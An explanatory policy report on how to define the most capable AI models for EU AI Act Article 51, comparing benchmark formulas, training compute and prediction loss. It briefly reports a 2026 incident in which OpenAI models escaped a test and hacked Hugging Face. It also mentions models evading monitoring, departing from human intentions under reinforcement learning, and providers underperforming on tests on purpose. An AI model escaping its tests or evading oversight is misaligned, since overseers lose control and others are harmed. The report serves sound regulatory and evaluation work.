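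The main text describes the method as "clearly sufficiently robust for all practical intents and purposes", but the annex describes the tests as preliminary and calls for a more rigorous analysis. The annex's caution seems right, because a high tau is fairly easy to achieve when the models differ this much. Their scores range from −3.96 to 3.11, and no plausible amount of noise would put the worst model ahead of the best.

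How well a legal threshold works depends on the few models near it. Even the smallest amount of noise in the table, 2.5 points on each test, typically moves a model's combined score by about 0.13, more than twice the gap between GPT-4o and Mistral Large. Reporting how often each model crossed the threshold would be more informative.

### Faults in the data

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that attracted worldwide attention in January 2025, ranks 31st of the 33 models. Hobbhahn and colleagues say it ranked so low because it kept running out of tokens before submitting an answer. They describe their data as a proof of concept with many known failures and warn that there may be other cases like this.

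QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model, ranks 32nd with 2.7% on MMLU-Pro and 1.5% on GPQA-diamond, although it scored 80.5% on HumanEval. Random guessing would give about 10% on MMLU-Pro and 25% on GPQA-diamond, so the testers probably weren't getting usable answers from it.

Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, has the opposite problem. It is listed at 73.3% on MATH level 5, slightly above the 73.0% of OpenAI's much more advanced o1-preview, which is hard to believe of a model that scored 8.3% on MMLU-Pro. Hobbhahn and colleagues used component analysis to fill in a few missing scores, possibly including this one, but the table does not mark which.

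These faults affect the formula as well as the ranking, because the formula's coefficients are calculated from all 33 models. Several models at the bottom score near zero on most tests. If some of those scores come from failures of the test software, part of the 69% of variance explained by the first component reflects whether the software worked. The example also omits both agent benchmarks, so the published formula has no coefficients for a third of the proposed basket.

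### Screening out weaker models

To save money, Hobbhahn and colleagues would test models in three steps. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro is not assumed to have high-impact capabilities and is not tested further. The others are tested on GPQA-diamond and MATH level 5, with cut-offs of 40% and 45% respectively. Only the models that remain are tested on HumanEval and the more expensive agent benchmarks and given a combined score. The percentages are illustrative.

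A faulty test can do more damage in this system because one low score may end the process. DeepSeek-R1 scored 49.9% on MMLU-Pro in the faulty run, so it would have been exempt after the first step.

The second step is also unclear about whether a model needs one low score or two to be exempt, because it only says "lower than 40% and 45% respectively". Llama 3.1 405B scored 35.9% on GPQA-diamond and 45.2% on MATH level 5. Claude 3 Opus scored 44.4% and 37.7%. Each model has only one score below the relevant cut-off, so both would be exempt if one low score is enough, but would continue to the third step if two are needed.

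Neither of these models would have reached the final threshold, but a model with more uneven scores might. One that scored 80% on MMLU-Pro, 39% on GPQA-diamond, 95% on MATH level 5 and 97% on HumanEval would have a combined score of 2.21, more than twice GPT-4o's. If a single low score were enough for an exemption, the regulator would never calculate that combined score. A law would have to specify whether a model is exempt when either score is low or only when both are, and requiring both seems safer.

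### Choosing and updating the reference model

The formula ranks models, but how many of them count as "most advanced" depends on the reference model, which Hobbhahn and colleagues leave to the regulator as a legal and political decision. They call their choice of GPT-4o arbitrary and suggest that OpenAI's o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic by July 2025. If the regulator had chosen o1-preview, which scored 2.79, only two of the 33 models would have qualified instead of nine.

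They recommend reviewing the benchmarks, threshold and test instructions every six months. At each review, the regulator would have to decide which models count as most advanced before it could set the threshold between the weakest of them and the strongest of the rest. As the threshold rose, older models would fall below it, which is the result that Hacker and colleagues object to in the Act's definition.

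A new basket of benchmarks would also require a new formula, because the coefficients and the constant depend on which models and benchmarks are in the table. A score of 0.99 in one edition would not mean the same as 0.99 in the next. To carry the threshold over, the regulator would have to run the old reference model on the new benchmarks, but the provider might have withdrawn that model by then.

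### When is a benchmark saturated?

Under the proposal, a benchmark leaves the basket once the three most capable models all score within 1 percentage point of its maximum. This rule is very strict. On GPQA-diamond, two questions are worth slightly more than 1 point, so each of the three models could miss only one. On the 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, all three would have to solve every task.

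Mistakes in the answer key could make the condition impossible to meet. If two questions were flawed, a model that answered all the others correctly could still fall outside the margin. Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge that some GPQA-diamond questions may be unanswerable or have wrong answers, so they would let the regulator lower the maximum.

The rule would have kept HumanEval, because the three best scores in the study's table are 97.0%, 95.1% and 93.9%. But Hobbhahn and colleagues thought it plausible that HumanEval no longer meaningfully separated the leading models by May 2025. They also thought that MMLU-Pro might be almost saturated.

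By late 2026 the basket was probably of little use for ranking the leading models. OpenAI's o3-mini, a small model from January 2025, had already scored 95.2% on MATH level 5, and models have improved greatly since. There seems to be no public set of scores for current models under the proposal's protocol, so it is harder to establish whether any of the six benchmarks formally meets the 1-point rule.

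A benchmark can stop distinguishing between models without meeting the rule for removal from the basket. ARC Prize's *Results*, a table from the foundation behind the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, lists ten models at exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, an older set of visual puzzles. Because that score is 1.5 points below the maximum, the benchmark would stay in the basket. A better rule would remove a benchmark when the differences between the leading models are no larger than the sampling error.

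### Could updates every six months keep up?

ARC-AGI-3 is not in the proposed basket, but its first eight months illustrate how the update cycle would work. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, presents a series of unfamiliar games without instructions. Players must work out each game's rules and goal by trial and error, and people can solve all the games. When the benchmark launched on 25 March 2026, ARC Prize (2026) put frontier AI's score at 0.26%.

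Soon afterwards GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-5.6 reached 7.8% in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard test setup and 99.9% with one adapted to OpenAI's models. In November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and 100% respectively, according to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

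If a regulator had adopted ARC-AGI-3 in April, with GPT-5.5 as its reference model and the next review in October, the threshold would have been 0.43%. By early October, Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5 had scored 2.82%, so it would have legally counted as one of the most advanced models even though it was far behind the leaders.

The combined formula would have failed even sooner. In a table containing only GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, the average ARC-AGI-3 score is 0.305% and the standard deviation is 0.125 percentage points. GPT-5.6's July score would have been about 60 standard deviations above that average, enough to outweigh its results on all the other tests. The criteria exclude benchmarks that are too easy to separate the leading models, but they would also need to exclude those that are still too hard.

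ARC-AGI-3 would also have failed two of the existing criteria. The standard run of GPT-6 Astra cost $26,098, about 26 times the suggested limit of $1,000. ARC Prize also bases its official scores on a semi-private set of games, but under the criteria the questions should be public. Hobbhahn and colleagues would let the regulator use a cheaper subset or hidden questions, but a subset has a larger sampling error, and providers cannot check their own models against questions they cannot see.

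### The setup can change the ranking

ARC Prize uses the same minimal standard setup for every company's models. In this setup, a model can carry forward the notes it saves. In the adapted setup, it also retains its private reasoning from one move to the next, and the software condenses long conversations to fit in the model's memory. ARC Prize reports the two results separately because they measure different things.

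OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) compares GPT-5.6 Sol's results on the public games with and without these features. With them, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. The official software discarded the model's earlier reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again after every move.

The effect was even larger for GPT-6 Astra. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, it scored 96.7% with the adapted setup and its reasoning effort set to "none". That is 34 points more than with the standard setup at maximum effort.

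Hobbhahn and colleagues expected a reasonable common setup to be good enough for comparing models, even if it did not bring out their best performance. The November results count against this. Faisal reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% with the standard setup, 11 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. ARC Prize's main table, which does not name the setup but evidently includes adapted ones, lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 100% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. A regulator that used one of these models as its reference would reach a different conclusion about the other depending on the setup.

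The choice also determines whether the benchmark counts as saturated. The three best scores in the main table are 100%, 99.95% and 99.09%, so the proposal's rule would retire ARC-AGI-3 less than eight months after its launch. With the standard setup, the best score is 81.2%, so the benchmark would stay in use.

ARC Prize defended its standard approach as a way to ensure fair comparisons, The Decoder reported. OpenAI replies, in effect, that every test measures a model together with its settings, and recommends using the settings that customers use. OpenAI's argument seems stronger for Article 51, since the Act is concerned with what a model is capable of. But if each company supplied its own setup, the models would not be tested in quite the same way. A regulator could test each model with both setups and use the higher score, at roughly twice the cost.

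### Rating tasks by the abilities they demand

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, start from the test questions instead of the models' total scores. Their method, ADeLe, has 18 scales for abilities such as reasoning, attention and knowledge of the natural sciences. An automated system uses a written description of each level to rate how much of each ability a question demands. Testers then measure how a model's success rate falls as the demands rise, which gives a profile of its abilities.

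The question about nitrogen in a sealed flask might be at level 2 for both scientific knowledge and quantitative reasoning. If a model usually succeeds at level 3 on both scales, it should get the question right. Researchers can rate the questions in a new benchmark the same way and predict how a model will do before it takes the test.

The ADeLe Team, which developed the method, reports how well it predicted whether 15 models would answer questions correctly. The measure is the probability that a question the model got right received a higher predicted chance of success than one it got wrong, so guessing would give 0.5. On types of task the predictor had not seen, this probability ranged from 0.73 to 0.85.

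The team argues that component analysis suits people better than AI models. It can only detect abilities that vary within the group under study, so if every model has an ability, or none does, the analysis will miss it. Human abilities have a fairly stable structure, but the population of AI models changes every few months. The method also needs a wide range of tests, which psychologists took decades to develop.

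As evidence, the team points out that different studies of language models have found one, two or three underlying factors. It similarly criticizes the Epoch Capabilities Index, whose scale also depends on which models and benchmarks are in the data. Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem themselves, noting that the populations of models and benchmarks are both volatile, which can make the results unstable.

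This objection has less force against a legal threshold than against a theory of intelligence. High-impact capabilities are defined relative to the leading models, so an ability that every model shares does not help decide which ones qualify. A more worrying problem is that component analysis could overlook an ability that only one new model has. A test of that ability would correlate weakly with other tests and so receive little weight, even if the ability was the main reason to regulate the model.

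The ADeLe Team also used its ratings to check whether 14 benchmarks measure the abilities their designers intended. MMLU-Pro and MATH, both in Hobbhahn and colleagues' basket, each scored 17%. For each, the team listed six abilities that the benchmark was meant to measure or did measure, and only one was both intended and measured. A combined score based on these tests may therefore be a poor guide to which abilities a model has.

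With ADeLe, a regulator would still have to make a political decision about which of the 18 abilities count and what level is high enough, or about how to merge them into one number again. *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models* combines abilities into one measure for a different part of the Act, the definition of a general-purpose model. It groups the abilities into four domains and combines the results into a measure of generality. Ten protein tasks that demanded the same abilities would therefore add little to the generality of a specialised model such as ESM3.

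Fixed scales would make updates easier, because level 4 would mean the same thing after new models appeared. The regulator could raise the required level without recalculating every older result. The regulator would still need questions difficult enough to test the leading models. Zhou and colleagues developed the first version of ADeLe with models no more advanced than OpenAI's o1, and have since asked other researchers to help build newer versions.

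## Would training compute or prediction loss make a better threshold?

Training compute is the better early warning, because a provider can calculate it before the model exists. But it is a weak guide to how capable the finished model will be, and it gets weaker as companies learn to do more with the same compute. Prediction loss, which measures how well a model guesses the next piece of text, reflects those efficiency gains. But it doesn't reflect most of what companies do to a model after the first stage of training, so a regulator would still need to test the finished model.

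### Estimating training compute

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in a study for the Joint Research Centre's collection, present two ways to estimate training compute. The hardware-based method starts from the chips:

**Compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × utilisation**

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach. It is often below 50% because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other.

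The parameter-based method is the rule of thumb already applied to ESM3:

**Compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

When a model processes a token, each parameter normally takes part in two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six.

Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from July 2024, to try both methods. Meta trained the model's 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the parameter-based estimate is 6 × 4.05 × 10^11 × 1.56 × 10^13, or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta gives the same figure.

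The hardware-based estimate uses Meta's reported figures of 30.84 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips and 38% to 43% utilisation. An H100 can do about 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second at the numerical precision Meta used. At 40% utilisation, the total is 30.84 × 10^6 × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4, or about 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

The second estimate is 16% higher, possibly because chip hours can include restarts and other work that the parameter formula leaves out. The gap makes no difference here, since both estimates are about four times the EU threshold. But for a model near 10^25 FLOP, the choice of method could decide whether the provider has to notify the Commission.

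Erben and colleagues suggest checking what providers declare by comparing the results of the two methods. If a provider's chip records implied three times as much compute as its parameter and token counts did, the AI Office would have a reason to ask what else the chips were doing. For undeclared training runs, they discuss protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters.

### The case for a compute threshold

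A provider has to decide how many chips to reserve long before it can run a benchmark. Erben and colleagues therefore propose that the provider notify the regulator when it commits resources to pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. With a capability test, the regulator would get its first information months later.

Large amounts of compute are also hard to hide. At 40% utilisation, 10^25 operations take about 7 million H100 hours, or 10,000 chips running for 29 days. That costs about $14 million at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. A company that spends this much leaves a record in contracts, invoices and electricity bills. Most companies use far less compute, so they can tell without testing that the presumption does not apply to them.

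Training compute does not depend on the wording of a prompt or the software around the model. Leaked test questions do not distort it, and a provider cannot reduce it by making the model answer badly.

What counts as training compute is still open to argument. In distillation, for example, a company trains a small model on the answers of a much larger one. Training the small model may take little compute, but generating those answers takes a great deal. Under Recital 111, the EU counts the compute used to generate synthetic data for training. The definition in California's law includes the original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, but does not mention synthetic data. The same model could therefore have different compute totals under the two laws.

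### What the compute figure misses

A count of training operations (FLOP) does not measure how well a company used them. Hobbhahn and colleagues point out that a model's capability can depend greatly on the quality of its training data, which a FLOP count does not capture. They build on work by Ruan and colleagues, who found that a combined benchmark score rises roughly in line with the logarithm of compute, so within a family of similar models, each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same amount to the score. Another company's models may score much higher or lower at the same compute, so the relationship is less useful for comparing companies, as a legal threshold does.

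Training methods also improve. If a new method makes training three times as efficient, a company can use 4 × 10^24 FLOP to build a model that would previously have needed 1.2 × 10^25. A model trained with the old method would exceed the EU threshold, while an equally capable model trained with the new method would not.

A legislator could lower the threshold to keep up with efficiency gains, but those gains also make it cheaper to build models that are no longer near the frontier. Regulating every model above a fixed level of danger requires lowering the threshold. Regulating only the most advanced models, as the definition of high-impact capabilities implies, may require raising it, because the leading developers combine better methods with more chips. Erben and colleagues propose regular reviews and continuing assessment by regulators and experts, which would at least make someone responsible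 for deciding whether to raise or lower the threshold.

Training compute excludes the compute a model uses after release. A model may produce a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or make several attempts and keep the best. The invented model that solves 70% of questions in one attempt would solve 99.8% in five with the same training compute, provided that something can recognise the right answer. A customer with a large budget can therefore get better results from a model than one would expect from the provider's training figures.

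### When compute and benchmarks disagree

The two measures can diverge widely. In data from Hobbhahn and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model from December 2024, easily passed the illustrative threshold, while Llama 3.1 405B fell short even though Meta used more than ten times as much compute to train it.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Combined benchmark score | 1.827 | 0.523 |
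| Above the illustrative 0.99 threshold? | Yes | No |
| Estimated training compute | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Above the EU's 10^25 threshold? | No | Yes |

The DeepSeek model has 671 billion parameters, but it is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token passes through only part of the network, about 37 billion parameters. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the parameter formula gives 6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 1.48 × 10^13, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 671 billion parameters by mistake would give 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP and put the model far above the threshold.

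DeepSeek's chip records support the lower figure. It reported 2.664 million chip-hours of pre-training on H800s, which have about the same peak speed as the H100. At 40% utilisation, that gives 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek did much of the calculation with less precise numbers, which these chips can process twice as fast. Even at 40% of that higher speed throughout, the total would be 7.6 × 10^24, still under 10^25. The later training stages added only about 5% to the chip time.

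The benchmark side of the comparison is less certain, because the study's data contain known failures. The study lists Llama 3.1 405B at 35.9% on GPQA-diamond, while DeepSeek's technical report gives it 51.1%. Substituting only that figure would raise Llama's combined score from 0.52 to about 1.02, just above the threshold. But DeepSeek also measured a higher score for GPT-4o, the reference model, at 49.9% instead of 43.9%. With both changes, the threshold would rise to about 1.19, and Llama would remain below it by a much smaller margin than before.

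DeepSeek-V3's position is more certain because it is more than 0.8 above the reference model. The compute presumption would not have covered it. The model could still have qualified under Article 51(1)(a), but DeepSeek would have had no warning from its training compute. Meta would have had to notify the Commission about Llama and then argue that it was not among the most capable models.

### Thresholds in four jurisdictions

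The American and South Korean thresholds are ten times higher than the EU's, and they work differently.

| Law | Training compute | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | None, but the provider can contest the presumption |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Annual revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties |
| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Similar to California's under the agreed amendments |
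| South Korea, AI Basic Act | At least 10^26 FLOP | Further criteria on how advanced the technology is and how serious its risks are |

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a "frontier model" by compute alone. Any company that trains one must publish certain information when it releases the model. If the company and its affiliates together had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year, it must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A start-up with little revenue could train an extremely capable model and avoid the heavier duties, whereas the EU makes no exception for companies with low revenue.

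New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a different test. A model had to exceed 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute, but the bill as passed also covered some models distilled from a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million. The distillation rule addressed a weakness of compute thresholds, which can miss a cheap model trained using an expensive one. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, she and the legislature agreed on amendments that brought it close to California's law.

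South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, leaves the compute threshold to a presidential decree. The government can therefore change the figure without a new act of parliament, much as the European Commission can change 10^25 by delegated act. Exceeding South Korea's threshold of 10^26 is necessary but not sufficient.

California's procedure is slower. From January 2027, its Department of Technology must advise the legislature each year on whether to update the definitions, but the legislature has to make the change. The legislature is already under pressure to revise the law. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen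 SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked the state to strengthen it after the incident.

Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* describes all three states' laws as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A model below the compute threshold in California or New York can be exempt from these duties however well it performs.

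### Leading models below 10^26

This became a practical problem in December 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, states that the company used fewer than 10^26 operations for most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan adds that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute have typically been too high.

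*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) relays a clarification on social media that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after pre-training, the first stage. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns rewards. If the figure had covered only pre-training, the legal totals could have been considerably higher.

On these numbers, most Claude models from 2026 are not frontier models under California's definition. Anthropic may still count as a frontier developer, because that takes only one model above 10^26 operations, and Kaplan's word "most" allows for one. In a reply to backslashN, the commenter Vladimir Nesov argues that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could well have exceeded that threshold. But the duty to publish information at release depends on the individual model, so a Claude model trained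 with 9 × 10^25 operations would be exempt even if no other company's model could match it.

Kaplan's statement is therefore strong evidence that 10^26 is too high to identify the most capable models. It is much weaker evidence about whether 10^25 is too high, because it gives only an upper limit. Models trained with 2 × 10^25 and 9 × 10^25 operations would both fit the statement, and the EU presumption would cover both. Kaplan says that many of the models used "considerably less" than 10^26, but the EU threshold would miss only those that used less than a tenth of that amount.

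The statement also doesn't show whether the EU threshold covers too many models. Llama 3.1 405B is far behind the leading models of late 2026, yet its training compute will always be above 10^25. To judge the threshold, the Commission would need compute figures and comparable capability scores for many models, so that it could count the leading models below the threshold and the weaker ones above it.

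The low figures also affect plans to limit AI development by monitoring large computing clusters. backslashN worries that unmonitored clusters may soon be big enough to train dangerous models. At the speeds assumed above, 10,000 H100 chips would need almost ten months to perform 10^26 operations. Nesov replies that the risk depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities need. He guesses that new training methods in 2026 were worth about a threefold increase in compute, and that a model at the level of Claude Fable 5.0 would still need about 10^26 operations. These are an outsider's guesses, and Nesov had to revise some of them after Kaplan's article. His earlier estimate for one series of Claude models was 3 × 10^26 operations.

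### What perplexity measures

If compute is a flawed threshold because some companies get more capable models from the same amount of it, a regulator could instead try to measure what a model has learned. Language models learn by predicting the next token in a text, and perplexity measures how well they predict it.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The tester does the same for each token, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results. The average is the log-perplexity, also called the cross-entropy loss or simply the loss. For N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N:

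**Log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N**

**Perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)**

If each word is one token, a model might give "really" a probability of 5%, "like" 20% and "chocolate" 1%. The product of the three is 0.0001, and its negative natural log is 9.21. Dividing by the three tokens gives a log-perplexity of 3.07, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 21.5. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 21.5 equally likely words. A better model might give the same words 5%, 40% and 2%, which reduces the perplexity to 13.6. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 100% would have a perplexity of 1, the lowest possible value.

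Perplexity depends on how much probability a model gives the correct token, while accuracy depends on whether the model ranks that token first. Consider a test of two questions, each with two possible answers. A model that gives the correct answer a probability of 51% both times gets both questions right, with a perplexity of 1.96. A model that gives it 99% the first time and 45% the second gets only one right, but has a better (lower) perplexity of 1.50. Such cases matter less over millions of tokens, but the two measures still differ.

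### OpenAI's proposal

In November 2026 Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested using this number to coordinate safety measures between companies. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most techniques in modern AI harness the intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict or compress a very large body of data. Prediction and compression are equivalent because a computer can store a more predictable token in fewer bits. If this is right, progress in prediction should be the best guide to where AI is heading.

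In Kaplan's summary of the proposal, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each company would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. The arrangement would be voluntary, but a law could use the same kind of limit.

Pachocki also published OpenAI's results on a test set taken from the company's code and kept out of training. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists several of the figures. The last two columns follow from the formula. "Typical probability" is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigned to the correct tokens.

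| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | About 50% |

Loss has an advantage over compute as the basis for a threshold because a more efficient training method reduces loss even if the number of operations stays the same. It also has an advantage over most benchmarks. Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss has held up remarkably well as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. A prediction test does not reach its maximum the way a set of 164 programming problems does, although no model can reduce the loss to zero because some text is inherently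 unpredictable.

Choosing the number is harder. The table seems to link 0.76 to new mathematics, but OpenAI made that link after seeing the model's results. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on the scale. A limit of 0.70 would therefore be precautionary, and nobody yet knows which dangerous capability, if any, appears at that level.

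### A sudden acceleration

OpenAI's loss fell slowly for years and then much faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, examines the log-perplexity of the 13 models in OpenAI's data and fits two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Before that month, log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year. Afterwards it fell by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. The calculation excludes an unreleased internal model.

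Going from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier rate but less than one year at the later rate. At the later rate, going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about five months, so models could pass a limit between two of the six-monthly reviews that Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend.

The acceleration is surprising because standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. In these laws, each tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the loss that training can still remove. If that remaining loss were 0.50 and each tenfold increase removed a fifth of it, the improvements would be 0.10, 0.08 and 0.064. A faster fall requires a much faster increase in compute, better methods, or a change in the measurement.

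Toby Ord, a philosopher who works on AI risk, has raised the last possibility, according to Mowshowitz. Mowshowitz doubts it but notes that OpenAI admits it has only a little held-out data. Another concern is that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

Changing the tokenizer affects the measured loss because loss is averaged per token. If one tokenizer divides a file into 400 tokens and a model's average loss is 0.80, the total loss is 320. If another tokenizer divides the same file into 320 longer tokens, a model that predicts the file equally well has the same total loss but an average of 1.00, so it looks much worse. If OpenAI did not correct for this, and the newer tokens cover more text, the chart understates the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and exaggerates the later acceleration.

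Dividing the total loss by the number of characters removes this problem, because both models then score 0.32 per character. The choice of text would still matter, since a model trained mostly on code would do better on OpenAI's test than one trained mostly on novels, even if the two were equally capable overall.

### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's disclosure and published Anthropic's own loss curve in return. He considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report on the article, gives the details.

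First, prediction loss doesn't reflect what models learn after pre-training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 have almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability and o1 scores 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137, against 149 for o3. A progressively stricter limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

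Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's own chart as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A regulator that watched only loss would have seen very little of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025, because most of that progress came from later training and the shift to reasoning models.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tries to measure how much this matters. He compares the Epoch Capabilities Index scores of models whose weights anyone can download. Among reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity, scores rose at 52% of the rate at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. The result was much the same whether he measured perplexity on code, web text or other data.

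If the same holds for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress, for example from 10 points a year to about 5. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to them, especially since a cap would give them a strong reason to put more effort into later training. The estimate is more useful as a warning against relying on the cap alone than as a forecast of its effect.

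Kaplan's second objection is that companies could easily change their training to make the loss look worse without making the model weaker. For example, a company might move some of its code from pre-training to a later stage. The base model would then do worse on a test of predicting code, while the finished model might program just as well. A provider could also deliberately get a low score on ordinary benchmarks, but it may be caught if customers use the finished model and find that it performs badly, whereas they rarely see a base model.

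The third objection is that a rule limiting only pre-training would lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of models departing from human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and, according to 凤凰网科技, has evidence that flawed environments helped cause some recent incidents. Lorica also cites Anthropic's response, which says companies could use a pause in pre-training to find better training methods. Their models might then improve abruptly once the limit moved.

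Kaplan would keep loss as a measurement, alongside the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last two are closer to the risks that worry him, but they are harder to quantify consistently across companies.

As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply. Pachocki anticipated part of the first objection in his original proposal, since he combined loss with other measurements and acknowledged that chain-of-thought reasoning does not reduce perplexity. It is less clear how he would answer the second objection. A company bound by a voluntary limit might cooperate in good faith, but a legal threshold would also have to work for companies that want to stay below it.

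### Could a law use loss?

Article 51 refers to "indicators" as well as benchmarks, so the Commission could in principle add a loss threshold by delegated act. Recital 111 would be an obstacle, because it calls for strong predictors of a model's capabilities. Lorica reports that GPT-4o and o3 have almost equal loss but differ by 22 points in capability, which makes it difficult to argue that loss alone meets that standard.

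The act would also have to specify the text on which loss is measured, the unit of measurement and the stage of training. OpenAI's test set comes from its private code, so other companies cannot use it. Providers could train on any test set the Commission published. If the Commission kept the text secret, it would need access to each provider's base model and to the probabilities the model assigns, which ordinary users of a finished model may not be able to see. Companies can also return to pre-training after a model's first release, so the act would have to define which version counts as the base model.

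A reporting duty would avoid much of this. Mowshowitz argues that figures need not be comparable between companies at first, because the change from one model to the next within the same family matters most. A provider that already notifies the Commission of its training compute could also report the loss of its new base model and the previous one, measured on the same text. A sudden drop in loss would give the AI Office a reason to test the finished model early, even if training compute had barely changed.

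## Can benchmarks show systemic risk as well as capability?

Benchmarks can show that a model has some of the abilities needed to cause harm, or that it tends to behave in harmful ways. They can't show how much harm will follow, because that also depends on who uses the model and how well their targets are protected.

A less capable model can be more dangerous than a more capable one. One company might build a model that leads every coding and mathematics test, but vet all its customers and keep the model on its own servers. Another might let anyone download a model that is two years behind, contains a good deal of virology knowledge and has guardrails that are easy to remove. The leading model would score far higher on the basket of benchmarks that Hobbhahn and colleagues propose, yet the older one might be more useful to a terrorist. Vanschoren (2025) argues in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks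 in Evaluating Systemic Risks* that general capability scores can miss such models.

Article 51 classifies the leading model as a systemic-risk model because of its capabilities. Actual risk matters when the provider does the assessment Article 55 requires, and when the Commission considers designating a less capable model under Annex XIII.

### What the Code of Practice requires

The main guide to that assessment is the Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice. The final text of July 2025, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), lists four risks that companies signing the chapter must always assess:

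- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks:** the model makes attacks or accidents with such materials easier or more damaging.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

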